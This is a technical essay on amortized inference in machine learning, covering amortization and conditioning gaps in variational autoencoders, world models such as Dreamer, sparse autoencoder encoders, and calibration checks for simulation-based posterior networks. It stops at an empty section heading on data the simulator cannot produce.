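Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) argue in *Amortized Inference Regularization* for restricting the encoder on purpose. ELBO training favours decoders whose posteriors the encoder can match, even if they model the data less well. Shu and colleagues use this pressure to discourage overfitting, which may occur when the decoder is trained on a small dataset. If the encoder can produce only smooth functions of the image, training pushes the decoder towards posteriors that vary smoothly with the image.

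One of their methods adds random noise to the encoder's input during training. They prove that the best encoder then maps an image to a compromise between the posteriors of nearby training images, with closer images weighted more heavily. If the posteriors belong to a standard family such as the Gaussians, the compromise is a weighted average of their natural parameters, which for Gaussians of equal variance means a weighted average of the means. More noise spreads the average over a wider neighbourhood.

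In the Gaussian example, suppose the network has full access to x but we add noise of variance 1 to its input during training. The best mean is then x/3 instead of x/2. This shift adds only 0.03 nats of error at x = 1 but 0.44 at x = 4. At x = 4, fewer neighbouring inputs lie on the side away from zero, so averaging over them pulls the mean towards zero. Smoothing therefore introduces its own systematic error, again largest for extreme cases.

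In experiments on three small image datasets, Shu and colleagues kept the decoder's architecture fixed and varied the encoder. For handwritten digits, they reported these averages on test images, in nats:

| Encoder | −log p(x) | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | 87.43 | 11.32 |
| Standard | 86.93 | 8.54 |
| Standard, partly trained with noise | 86.46 | 6.34 |

Lower is better in both columns, so the larger encoder made both the inference and the generative model worse. Cremer and colleagues had found that a larger encoder harmed only the inference on new images. The noise also helped the generative model on the other two datasets, but the inference gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56, on one of them, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. In almost all cases, too much regularization made the model underfit.

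Whether enlarging the network helps depends on which part grows. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* separately varied the number of hidden variables and the width of the other layers in models of small colour photographs. Adding hidden variables, which also adds weights next to z, improved results on test images and reduced the amortization gap. Widening the other layers of the encoder and decoder first helped and then hurt when there were few hidden variables, but kept helping when there were many. Because the encoder and decoder grew together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of encoder size.

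More training data may make restriction unnecessary. In the same paper, replacing the training images with samples from a diffusion model kept the difference between training and test ELBO near zero at every width tested. Using about ten times as many samples as original images gave nearly the full benefit. The diffusion model had learned from those same images, so its samples gave the encoder many more distinct inputs but no new information about the world.

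Zhang and colleagues compared the two remedies by training encoders further, either with added noise or on an equal mix of real and decoder-generated images. For digits, the storage size fell from about 157 bits per image to 150 with the best noise level and 147 with the mixture. For small photographs, it fell by about 3 bits with noise and 60 with the mixture, out of some 14,000. The mixture did better on all three datasets they tried. But they kept the decoder fixed, so the comparison doesn't test Shu and colleagues' other claim, that a restricted encoder leads to a better decoder. Restriction seems most useful when data is scarce and the decoder is likely to overfit. If good simulated inputs are available, the evidence favours training on more of them.

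### When the gap can be closed

With enough capacity and data, the network in the Gaussian example could learn to output x/2 and close its gap completely. Some models do not allow this. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, study datasets in which each observation x_n has its own hidden variable z_n, and a parameter θ may affect them all. Per-case inference fits a separate distribution to each z_n, treating the hidden variables as independent. To match it, the network needs what they call an ideal inference function, which maps every x_n to exactly the parameters that the separate fit would choose. Two conditions must hold:

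- Such a function exists, which depends on the generative model. If two equal observations need different answers, no function of x_n can give both.
- The network can represent the function, which depends on its architecture.

They prove that, in general, an ideal inference function of x_n alone exists exactly when the model is a simple hierarchical model:

p(θ, z, x) = p(θ) × product over n of p(z_n|θ) × p(x_n|z_n, θ)

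Each hidden variable depends only on θ, and each observation depends only on θ and its own hidden variable. The standard variational autoencoder has this structure.

The network needs only x_n as input, even though the other observations carry information about θ and so affect the posterior of z_n. In one of Margossian and Blei's examples, x_n is the sum of an unknown common level θ, a multiple of z_n and noise. The best estimate of z_n is proportional to x_n minus the average of all the observations. This average is the same for every n, so the network can store it in its weights. Three numbers suffice for 10,000 observations or for a million. The stored average is specific to one dataset, though, and Margossian and Blei leave open how well such a function works on later data.

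A time series can break the first condition. In their saw time series, z_n depends on the previous observation. Suppose z_n is centred on x_(n−1) with variance 1, and x_n is z_n plus noise of variance 1. If x_n is 2, the best estimate of z_n is 1 when the previous observation was 0, and 3 when it was 4. A network that receives only x_n must give the same estimate in both cases, just like the sign-only network. In their simulation with 1,000 observations, a network with 20 units per hidden layer did not match the separate fits when it received only x_n, but four units per layer were enough when it also received x_(n−1).

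For some models, widening the input by a fixed amount does not close the gap. In a hidden Markov model, the states form a chain, so every observation carries information about every state, but most about the states near it. Margossian and Blei prove that for some hidden Markov models, no ideal function exists unless its input is the entire dataset. They argue that the same reasoning applies to Gaussian processes, which are models of unknown functions. The theorem does not give the size of the remaining gap, which could be small if distant observations matter little.

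### Two provable gaps

A network that receives all the data can still discard information it needs for accurate inference. Neural processes, which infer a whole function from example points, encode each point as a list of numbers and average the lists. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* gives an example with two points between 0 and 1, each encoded as the single number √2 cos(πx). The codes for points at 0.10 and 0.90 average to zero, as do the codes for points at 0.45 and 0.55, so the network must treat the two pairs alike. But the first pair is more informative, leaving a posterior variance of 0.30 compared with 0.94 for the second.

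Second-order pooling instead averages products of the encoded numbers, which here are their squares. The squares do not cancel, so the two pairs become distinguishable. In general, the posterior covariance has d(d+1)/2 separate entries. A plain average supplies only d numbers, while the products supply d(d+1)/2, so with products the gap shrinks as 1/n² instead of 1/n. With d = 3, the measured gap at 50 points was 0.0082 nats for the plain average and 0.0016 nats for the products. At 500 points, the gaps were 0.0014 and 0.000028 nats.

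These gaps are small and shrink with more data, but the paper also finds an error that persists. In an exact Gaussian process, the uncertainty of a prediction depends on the locations of the example points, not their measured values. The neural process computes its uncertainty from a summary that mixes locations and values, so its variance changes even when only the values change. In a trained network, this effect levelled off instead of disappearing as the number of points grew from 5 to 1,000. The proposed remedy is to compute the variance from the locations alone, which is sound when the prior is known and fixed. If the network must also learn what kind of function it is predicting, the values may carry information about the uncertainty.

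For the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to read a model's internal concepts, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states a condition much like Margossian and Blei's: the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to find the best sparse code for each activation. The standard encoder is not expressive enough. For example, three features in two dimensions can be drawn as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, each with a strength of zero or more, and at most two active at once. The encoder measures how far the activation points along each arrow and sets negative results to zero. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the encoder correctly outputs 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are both active at strength 1, it outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A search over pairs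 of features would recover the true strengths, but the encoder understates both every time they occur together.

O'Neill and colleagues prove that no choice of weights can fix this for all combinations of features by comparing features alone and in pairs. When only the first feature is active, the second unit must output zero, so its input from the first feature must be zero or negative. When both are active, the second unit must output exactly the second feature's strength, so its input from the first feature must be exactly zero. The same holds for every pair, so the encoder would need a separate dimension for each feature, but there are more features than dimensions.

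The theorem concerns exact recovery of every allowed combination in one pass. An encoder could still be nearly right on most of the combinations that actually occur, and the theorem does not cover encoders with hidden layers. In simulations with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, O'Neill and colleagues scored each method by the correlation between recovered and true strengths. When they trained encoders directly on the true strengths, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than a standard one. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

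The evidence from a real language model is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues extracted 16,896 features from one layer of GPT-2 with each of three methods, then had one copy of GPT-4o describe a sample of the features and another predict from the descriptions where each feature would be active. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the standard one. A method that searches separately for each activation also scored about 0.6, although it should have had the smallest amortization gap. They think they trained that method poorly. Until someone repeats the test with a better version, the result supports using larger encoders but does not establish that the amortization gap makes the standard features harder to interpret.

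## Tracking a changing world from partial observations

Robots and game-playing agents often can't infer the current state from the latest observation alone. Margossian and Blei's saw time series is a simple example of this problem. A single camera image shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving, and it doesn't show a ball that has rolled behind a box. An agent therefore has to keep an estimate of the hidden state and update it with each new image. Learned world models often do this with an inference network that runs once per time step. Many of these networks receive only past and present observations, although the ELBO compares their output with a posterior that also depends on later ones.

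### Prediction and correction

Suppose a robot in a corridor estimates that it is 10 metres from the door, with variance 1. It drives 2 metres further away, and wheel slip adds a variance of 1, so the predicted position is 12 with variance 2. A sensor whose noise also has variance 2 now reads 13. Since the prediction and the reading are equally reliable, Bayes' rule puts the new estimate halfway between them, at 12.5, and the variance falls to 1. Repeating this cycle of prediction and correction is called filtering, and each cycle yields the posterior given everything observed so far.

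The calculation requires known rules for the wheels and the sensor. PlaNet, an agent from 2019 that learned from camera images, and its successors in the Dreamer series use neural networks for both steps instead. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the version called DreamerV3. Its world model has four parts:

- A recurrent network updates a memory from the previous memory, the previous hidden state and the agent's last action: h_t = f(h_(t−1), z_(t−1), a_(t−1)).
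- A dynamics predictor outputs p(z_t|h_t), a distribution over the new hidden state that does not use the new image.
- An encoder, which is the inference network, takes the memory and the new image x_t and outputs the corrected distribution q(z_t|h_t, x_t).
- Further networks use h_t and a sample of z_t to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

PlaNet's hidden state z_t was Gaussian. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) replaced it with a set of categorical variables, and DreamerV3 kept this change.

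Three losses train the world model. The prediction loss measures errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and the continuation. The other two losses measure KL(q || p), the divergence of the corrected distribution from the predicted one. The dynamics loss holds the encoder's output fixed and moves the prediction towards it. The representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, holds the prediction fixed and moves the encoder's output towards it. Both losses stop affecting training when the divergence is below 1 nat, because otherwise the model could make prediction trivial by leaving most of the image out of z_t. Without the weights and the 1-nat floor, the gradients of these two losses would add up to the gradient of a single KL(q || p) term, so training would amount to maximizing the ELBO for the sequence.

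The same divergence affects the two networks differently. Many images can follow the same memory h_t. The predictor's output is the second argument of KL(q || p), so its best output is close to the ordinary average of the encoder's outputs for all those images, and this average can cover several possible futures. The encoder's output is the first argument, where minimizing the divergence tends to give a geometric mean, as it did for the network that registered only the sign of its input.

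The agent learns to act from imagined futures, each starting from a state that the encoder inferred from recorded experience. The model has no images for later steps, so it samples z_t from the predictor, chooses an action, updates the memory and repeats for 16 steps. An error in the starting state therefore affects every step of the imagined future.

This design is still in use. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares three variants that all sample z_t from the encoder while observing and from the predictor while imagining. They differ mainly in what shapes the hidden state. For example, DreamerV3 reconstructs the observation, while R2-Dreamer aligns the hidden state with the encoder's internal summary of the image.

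*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, a newer design with no separate q over hidden states. One network compresses each video frame into a list of numbers, and a transformer predicts the next frame's numbers from earlier frames and actions. The transformer can infer hidden causes only from up to 9.6 seconds of earlier frames, and its simulated world stays consistent only within that time. People who tried 16 tasks inside its simulation of the game Minecraft could complete 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. Since the transformer learns to predict the next frame from past frames alone, the problem described next does not apply to it directly.

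### A product where a mixture is right

The corridor robot has to act on what it has observed so far, but during training the whole sequence is available, and later observations carry information about earlier states. Suppose the robot drives another 2 metres, predicts 14.5, and the sensor reads 18. The new estimate is 16.25. The high reading also suggests that the robot was already further along than it had estimated, so the estimate of its previous position rises from 12.5 to about 13.4, and the variance of that estimate falls from 1 to 0.75. Revising past estimates in this way is called smoothing.

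Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, worked out what happens when an inference network sees only part of the data, C, and not the rest. The network must give the same output for all sequences that agree on C. ELBO training minimizes the average of KL(q(z|C) || p(z|C, rest)) over those sequences, and the best shared output is again a geometric mean of the posteriors:

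q(z|C) ∝ exp(E[log p(z|C, rest)])

where E averages over the possible values of the rest. The correct posterior given C alone is instead

p(z|C) = E[p(z|C, rest)]

The correct posterior is a mixture of the full posteriors p(z|C, rest), whereas the geometric mean is a weighted product of them. Bayer and colleagues call the resulting error the conditioning gap. It remains even when the approximation and amortization gaps are both zero, so a larger network or a richer variational family cannot remove it.

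In the corridor, the correct variance after the first reading is 1. If the training sequences end with the second reading, the product has a variance of 0.75. That variance would be correct given both readings, but the network has only the first. The error averages only 0.17 nats because the second reading changes the estimate of the earlier position very little.

The error is much worse when later observations reveal which of several distinct possibilities is true. Suppose a ball rolls behind a box and stops near the left or the right end, each equally likely, and later frames will show which. Given those frames, the posterior is a Gaussian centred 30 cm to the left or right of the middle, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The mixture has a peak near each end. The product is a single Gaussian centred on the middle, also with a standard deviation of 10 cm. It puts 95% of its probability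 within 20 cm of the middle, where the ball is only 16% of the time.

The product is concentrated in the middle because it is small wherever either posterior is very low. Near the right end, the posterior for "left" is almost zero, so the product is small however well "right" fits. The middle fits both poorly, but neither posterior is as close to zero there. As with the sign-only network, the disagreement between "left" and "right" adds no uncertainty.

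Bayer and colleagues also give an extreme example in which the network receives no observation. A hidden cause z has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation is x = az plus noise of variance 0.1. With a² = 0.9, x has variance 1, which matches the data. The posterior given x has mean 0.95x and variance 0.1. Without x, the network should output the prior, N(0, 1), but the output that maximizes the average ELBO is N(0, 0.1). (The paper gives an even smaller variance, because its formula treats 0.1 as a standard deviation at that point.) The 90% interval of N(0, 0.1) contains the true z only 40% of the time. Training still favors this overconfident output, because its average divergence from the full posteriors is 4.5 nats, compared with 7.85 nats for the correct answer, N(0, 1).

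The generative model also gets worse. If training can change a, the average ELBO for the best shared q is a constant minus ½ log(1 + 10a²), which is highest at a = 0. At that value, z has no effect on x, and the model predicts a variance of 0.1 for data whose variance is 1. The decoder adapts to a poor approximation, as in variational autoencoders, but here the approximation is poor because inputs are missing.

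### Surprises become noise in the dynamics

A model of a changing world that cannot revise its earlier beliefs can learn a wrong rule for how states change. In *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Becker and Neumann (2022) illustrate this with a person who says that a closed box contains a hamster. When the box opens, a cat jumps out. A model that cannot revise its earlier belief has to infer that hamsters sometimes turn into cats, whereas one that can revise it infers that the person was probably wrong.

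The same effect occurs with the corridor robot. If its earlier position estimate stays at 12.5, reaching 16.25 means it moved 3.75 metres, 1.75 more than intended. Smoothing raises the earlier estimate to about 13.4, which leaves only 0.9 metres of movement unexplained. A model trained without smoothing therefore attributes too much of each unexpected reading to wheel slip and overestimates the noise in the robot's movement.

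Becker and Neumann tested this on 1,000 simulated sequences from a linear system with four hidden variables and a true transition variance of 0.01. Training with smoothing recovered that variance. Training with the inference scheme of PlaNet and Dreamer, which ignores later observations, produced a much larger variance and an estimate of the transition rule about ten times further from the truth. Smoothing gave the same results whether it was calculated exactly or done by a neural network, which suggests that the difference came from the training objective rather than the network. The size of the effect may be different in Dreamer, which uses weighted losses instead of the plain ELBO used in this test.

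### When later observations matter

Bayer and colleagues trained world models on three kinds of real data. They compared a partial encoder, which sees only the past and present, with a full one, which sees the whole sequence. A third, semi-conditioned encoder also sees only the past and present, except that it looks a few steps ahead to infer the first state. The test ELBOs were as follows (higher is better, and the scales differ between rows):

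| Data | Partial | Semi | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one row of pixels at a time | −98.99 | not tested | −88.45 |
| Drone positions | not tested | 2.13 | 2.41 |
| Traffic speed at one point on a motorway | −2.97 | −2.75 | −2.78 |

The digits show the largest difference, about 10.5 nats. The top rows of an image may fit a 3, an 8, a 9 or a 0, and later rows settle which it is, as with the ball behind the box. A higher ELBO could come from better inference alone, without a better generative model. To check this, a classifier labelled 10,000 images generated by each model. The real digits are almost evenly distributed, with a divergence of 0.002 from uniform. The divergence was 0.015 for images from the fully conditioned model and 0.098 for those from the partial model. Among the partial model's images, only the 1s and 3s had the right frequencies. The missing inputs had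 therefore harmed the generative model as well.

Bayer and colleagues gave the models only the drone's positions and control data, not its orientation. They left out the partial encoder because it cannot infer the initial velocity and acceleration from one position. To compare the generative models fairly, they discarded both encoders and inferred the current state with a particle filter, a sampling method that uses only the generative model. The fully conditioned model's predictions were more concentrated around the drone's true final position in almost all cases.

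On the traffic speed data, the fully conditioned encoder did no better than the semi-conditioned one on the test set, though it was slightly ahead on the validation set (−2.69 against −2.73). Bayer and colleagues suspect that looking ahead at the first seven measurements is enough to infer a sensible starting state. The partially conditioned encoder did clearly worse than both.

The gap vanishes when the missing data would add nothing to what the network already knows about z. This is approximately true in two situations:

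- The dynamics are nearly deterministic, so the previous state and action already determine the next state.
- The current observation reveals the state, so there is little left for later observations to add.

Popular benchmarks for reinforcement learning, such as simulated robots, tend to have deterministic dynamics. Bayer and colleagues conjecture that this is why several earlier studies found little benefit from full conditioning.

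Becker and Neumann's experiments with agents fit this conjecture. Their world model computes the smoothed posterior with exact formulas for Gaussians in a learned hidden space. On the standard, almost deterministic control tasks, it performed about as well as the model used in PlaNet and Dreamer. It outperformed that model when they added noise to the actions and hid parts of the images, or supplied only one in every four to eight images. But their model also represented uncertainty about its own dynamics, so smoothing may not explain the whole advantage.

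Using a backward-running network to add smoothing to the Dreamer-type model made its agents worse on the standard tasks. Becker and Neumann think the exaggerated noise normally keeps the agent from relying on overconfident predictions in situations it has rarely seen. A more accurate posterior may not improve the agent if the old error was compensating for another weakness.

An agent that acts in real time can't wait for later observations, so even if its model is trained on full sequences, it needs a good estimate of the current state from the observations so far. Becker and Neumann's model computes its smoothed estimates from filtered ones, so the agent can use the filtered estimates directly. *Amortized Filtering and Smoothing with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) trains one network to infer the current state from past observations and another to infer an earlier state from a later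 one. Together they describe the smoothed posterior, but the agent needs only the first to act.

Other work aims mainly at better training. In *Efficient Learning of Deep State Space Models via Importance Smoothing*, Brady, Nüsken and Li (2026) draw several candidate states for each time step from a network that sees the full sequence, then weight every path through the candidates by how well it fits the dynamics and the observations. They prove that the resulting bound is at least as tight as the standard ELBO. Their method also trained ten times faster than the fastest competing method based on particle filters.

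### How a state error grows

Even a perfect dynamics model makes bad predictions from a bad starting state. If an encoder estimates a car's speed as 18 metres per second when it is really 20, the predicted position will be 6 metres off after three seconds. In general, the error in a predicted state has two sources at each step, which *Analysis of Error Propagation in Autoencoder-Based Reduced-Order Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) separates: the old error, carried forward by the learned dynamics, and a new error from the latest prediction. For a single number that the dynamics multiply by L at each step, with a new error d each time,

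e_k = L × e_(k−1) + d

Here e_0 is the error in the inferred starting state. The table compares the error after 15 steps for an agent with a wrong start and perfect dynamics with that for an agent with a perfect start and slightly wrong dynamics:

| L | e_0 = 1, d = 0 | e_0 = 0, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.1 | 4.18 | 3.18 |

The starting error fades and the dynamics error levels off when L is below 1, but both grow geometrically when L is above 1. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves corresponding bounds on the accumulated dynamics error for models with many hidden variables. In a real model, L varies. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) measured how strongly LeWM, a recent world model, amplifies small errors, and found that the amplification varies substantially with the current state even when the actions are the same.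 Two encoder errors of equal size can therefore grow by very different amounts.

New observations usually limit accumulated error, because each correction replaces part of it with fresh information. *Deep Koopman Sensing* (2026) notes that a given correction may not reduce the error. The benefit also depends on how well the model has learned. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained a PlaNet-style model on only 50 demonstrations per task and tested it under conditions unlike the training data. Using new observations lowered its prediction error by just 3 to 8%.

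### Separating bad inference from bad dynamics

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) used simple simulated tasks with known true states and dynamics to test where prediction errors come from. For their main measure, the model predicts ahead from an inferred state without new observations, and they compare its prediction with the state the encoder infers from the real later observations. A score of 100% means perfect agreement.

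One experiment used exact dynamics and corrupted only the encoder. The score at 30 steps collapsed because small encoder errors grew during the prediction. A separate network could still read the physical state accurately from the encodings, and the agent could still earn high rewards, perhaps because it planned again after each new observation.

They then trained three world models on a task in which a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. Images do not directly show how fast the cart and pole are moving, so some models also received the true velocities. In testing, these models received the velocities only at the start. The scores after 10 predicted steps were:

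| World model | True state as input | Images | Images and true velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Poor velocity estimates account for most of the loss at this range for TD-MPC2, which learns its hidden state without reconstructing images. Further ahead, the dynamics seem to matter more. A version given a single image and the true velocity scored 79.5% at 10 steps but only 5.0% at 30, although the velocity error in its encodings was under 2%. Giving DreamerV3 the true velocity did not help, possibly because its encoder received it but its predictor did not.

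The score compares predictions with the encoder's own later output, so a prediction can score perfectly even if the encoder makes the same mistake every time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also checked the encodings against the true physical state. But they did not search for the best posterior for each case, so their results do not show how much of the encoder's error is amortization gap and how much is conditioning gap.

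The balance between the two sources of error varies with the problem. *Learning Aerosol Coagulation Dynamics in Latent Space with a Scale-Covariant Neural ODE* (2026) predicts how airborne particles merge over time. On 2,000 test runs, the error from encoding and decoding the true state was at least three times the error that prediction added, even 48 hours ahead, so a more accurate dynamics model would have helped little.

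*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a driving simulator. The study trained a PlaNet-style world model and a small network that detects obstacles from the model's hidden state. On states inferred from real images, the detector scored a scene with an obstacle higher than a scene without one 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This fell to 79% after one imagined step and 71% after fifteen. The encoder had captured information about many obstacles that the dynamics model then gradually lost.

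Some of this decline may come from the detector, which was trained only on inferred states and may work less well on imagined ones. Kwon and colleagues argue that this mismatch would cause a single drop at the first step, but the mismatch could also grow as imagined states drift further from inferred ones. Kwon and colleagues trained only one world model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

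The planner also had a warning signal, the disagreement among five networks that each predicted the next state. It distinguished scenes with obstacles from clear ones only 52% of the time, little better than guessing. The five networks had learned from the same data and left the obstacles out of their predictions in the same way, so their agreement was no evidence that the road was actually clear.

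## Posterior networks trained on simulations, and data unlike the training set

In science, the generative model is often a simulator that researchers wrote, for example of an epidemic, two colliding black holes or a person making quick decisions. The simulator stays fixed while the inference network trains, so unlike the decoder of a variational autoencoder, it can't adapt to the network's weaknesses. Researchers also know the true causes behind every simulated dataset, and for some models a slower method such as MCMC can compute a reference posterior. Scientific inference is therefore an especially good setting for testing how accurate a network's fast answers are.

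### Neural posterior estimation

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to infer an infection rate and a recovery rate from a snapshot showing who is currently ill. Computing the probability of the snapshot for given rates would require a sum over every chain of infections that could have led to it. Neural posterior estimation needs only the ability to run the simulator:

1. Draw the parameters θ (here the two rates) from a prior.
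2. Run the simulator with these parameters and record the data x.
3. Repeat this thousands or millions of times.
4. Train a network to output a distribution q(θ|x) that maximizes the average of log q(θ|x) over the simulated pairs.
5. Give the trained network the real snapshot, and use its output as the approximate posterior.

Step 4 minimizes KL(p || q), the direction that favours covering all plausible causes. The output is often a normalizing flow rather than a Gaussian.

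Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, trained a posterior network on simulations to supplement a small clinical study with data from an older one. The network took about 8 milliseconds per pair of datasets, roughly a thousand times faster than the MCMC-based methods they compared it with. They point out that the approximation is valid only for the kinds of data that the training simulator covers.

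### Checking calibration with ranks

Many simulators are too complicated for any reference method. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that doesn't need one. The test draws a true parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, and draws several samples from the computed posterior for those data. It then counts how many samples are smaller than the true parameter, and this count is the parameter's rank.

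If the posterior is correct, the true parameter is equally likely to have any rank among the samples. The true parameter produced the data, so given the data, it is a draw from the posterior, just like the samples. With three samples, the true parameter is equally likely to be the smallest, second smallest, third smallest or largest of four interchangeable numbers.

In the earlier Gaussian example, z has a prior variance of 1 and x is z plus noise of variance 1. Suppose z is 0.8 and x comes out as 1.4. The correct posterior has mean 0.7 and variance 0.5, and three samples from it might be 0.1, 0.6 and 1.3. Two of them are below 0.8, so the rank is 2. Over many repetitions, a network with the right mean but the wrong standard deviation would give these ranks:

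| Network's standard deviation | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half the correct value | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Twice the correct value | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Half for some observations, twice for equally many others | 26% | 24% | 24% | 26% |

An overconfident network produces a U-shaped histogram, because the true value too often lies above or below all the samples. An underconfident one produces a hump, and a network whose means are consistently too high or too low produces a slope.

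*OneFlowSBI (2026)*, which trains one network to answer several kinds of inference question, tested calibration on 1,000 simulated datasets, with 399 samples for each. With 30,000 training simulations, the posteriors were well calibrated on most tasks but clearly overconfident on one, in which 92 of the observed values were pure noise.

### Why a good average can hide bad answers

The last row of the table is nearly uniform, although all of that network's posteriors are wrong. In 1,000 tests, the two outer ranks would differ this much from their expected share by chance about a fifth of the time. A histogram based on more samples per test would reveal this pair of errors, but other errors can cancel more completely. Talts and colleagues state that their test offers no guarantee for any single observation.

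A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes simulation-based calibration perfectly, since the true parameters also come from the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that earlier versions of the test could never detect this failure. They propose ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood. The true parameter will usually explain the data better than samples from the prior, so its rank will be too high too often. The network that inferred link probabilities from graphs fell short on a test of this kind.

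Serious errors can also go unnoticed if they affect only a small part of the prior. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) therefore test the region around the real data. They draw a parameter from the posterior for those data, use it to simulate a second dataset, and compute a new posterior from both datasets. Over repeated draws, the parameter's rank among samples from the new posterior should again be uniformly distributed.

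One experiment tested calibration with MCMC on a model of 50 groups with five measurements each, written in two mathematically equivalent ways. Both versions passed the ordinary test with 500 simulated datasets. But one version was miscalibrated for the overall mean and the spread between groups around a dataset whose groups differed widely while measurements within each group agreed closely. The other version failed around a dataset with the opposite pattern. The MCMC software also issued warnings in this example. Amortized networks have no comparable built-in diagnostics, but they can run hundreds of extra inferences in seconds.

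However, if the network's posterior is too narrow, this local test may miss the region containing the true parameter. In *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods*, Picchini (2026) instead draws the test parameters from a broadened posterior. Without the broadening, the method reduces to that of Säilynoja and colleagues.

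### The discovery of widespread overconfidence

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* that the problem extended beyond a few badly trained networks. They tested seven inference methods on seven problems, from a toy example to gravitational waves. They varied the number of training simulations from 1,024 to 131,072 and, for the amortized methods, trained five networks at each size. Then they simulated at least 5,000 new datasets and recorded how often the network's credible regions, such as the 95% region, contained the true parameters.

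Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, and the errors tended to be worse with few simulations. Training on simulated pairs should favour wide distributions when the objective is averaged over unlimited simulations, but with only a thousand, a network can concentrate too much probability near the parameters in its training set.

Amortized methods did better than those that built a posterior for one dataset at a time. Many of the latter work in rounds, using each estimate to choose parameters for the next simulations. If an early estimate wrongly excludes the true parameter, later rounds may never simulate the data that would correct it. Checking these methods also took much more computation, because each test dataset needed a new run of the whole procedure. With only 300 test datasets per setting, they took about 2,800 days of processor time on the shared problems, compared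 with 200 for an amortized method.

Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks gave consistently higher coverage than a single network, though sometimes it was still too low. Hermans and colleagues also suggested correcting the stated probabilities after training. If a network's 95% regions contain the truth only 90% of the time, one can report a wider region that reaches 95%. This corrects coverage on average, but not necessarily for a particular dataset.

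Later training methods were designed to reduce overconfidence. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes "balancing", which adds a term to the training objective to favour calibrated or underconfident posteriors. In experiments, balanced methods often produced such posteriors. A second approach replaces the single set of network weights with a distribution over weights, so that uncertainty about the network widens the posterior. This reduced overconfidence even with few simulations, which matters when each simulation takes a lot of computation.

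Delaunoy argues that overconfidence does more harm to science than underconfidence, because an interval that is too narrow can lead researchers to reject a correct theory, while one that is too wide only keeps them from rejecting a wrong one. This is a good reason to prefer caution when testing theories, but caution doesn't make the posterior more accurate, and an extremely cautious network would just return the prior.

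### Information lost before inference begins

A network can return the prior for one parameter while inferring the others well. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how training gets stuck in this state. In many posterior networks, a summary network compresses the data x into a short list of numbers s(x), and a second network turns these numbers into a posterior. If one of the numbers carries almost no information early in training, the second network learns to ignore it. The training signal for the summary network passes through the second network, so an ignored number receives almost no signal that could make it informative.

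Even a perfect second network cannot recover what the summary has discarded. The average loss is

KL(p(θ|x) || p(θ|s(x))), averaged over x = I(θ; x) − I(θ; s(x))

where I(θ; x) is the mutual information, the average number of nats that the data provide about the parameters. This loss is zero only if the summary keeps everything in the data that bears on θ.

To find out which part has failed, Olischläger and colleagues measure how well linear combinations of the summary numbers can reproduce each direction in parameter space, and report the correlation for the worst direction. Where possible, they compare the summaries with posterior means from a reference method. A low correlation suggests that the summary network has failed. If the correlation is high but the posterior is still poor, the second network is more likely to be the source of the error.

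The true parameters can replace the reference means, but then even a perfect summary may score below 1. In the Gaussian example, x contains all the available information about z, but noise limits its correlation with z to 0.71. The measure can also fail to detect that a summary has lost information about the uncertainty if the summary preserves the posterior mean.

In one test, the networks inferred 17 parameters from simulated images of gravitational lenses, in which a massive object bends the light of a more distant one. The worst correlation was 0.61 for one type of posterior network and 0.73 for another. Olischläger and colleagues then added a loss that directly trains the summary network to predict the parameters. This raised both values to at least 0.87 and reduced the errors in the two parameters that had been hardest to recover.

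The extra loss did not help on every problem. On one involving social contacts among mice, three of the four summary networks already had high correlations and did not improve. The fourth improved slightly but still did worse than the others, which suggests that it was limited by its architecture rather than its training.

### Data the simulator cannot produce

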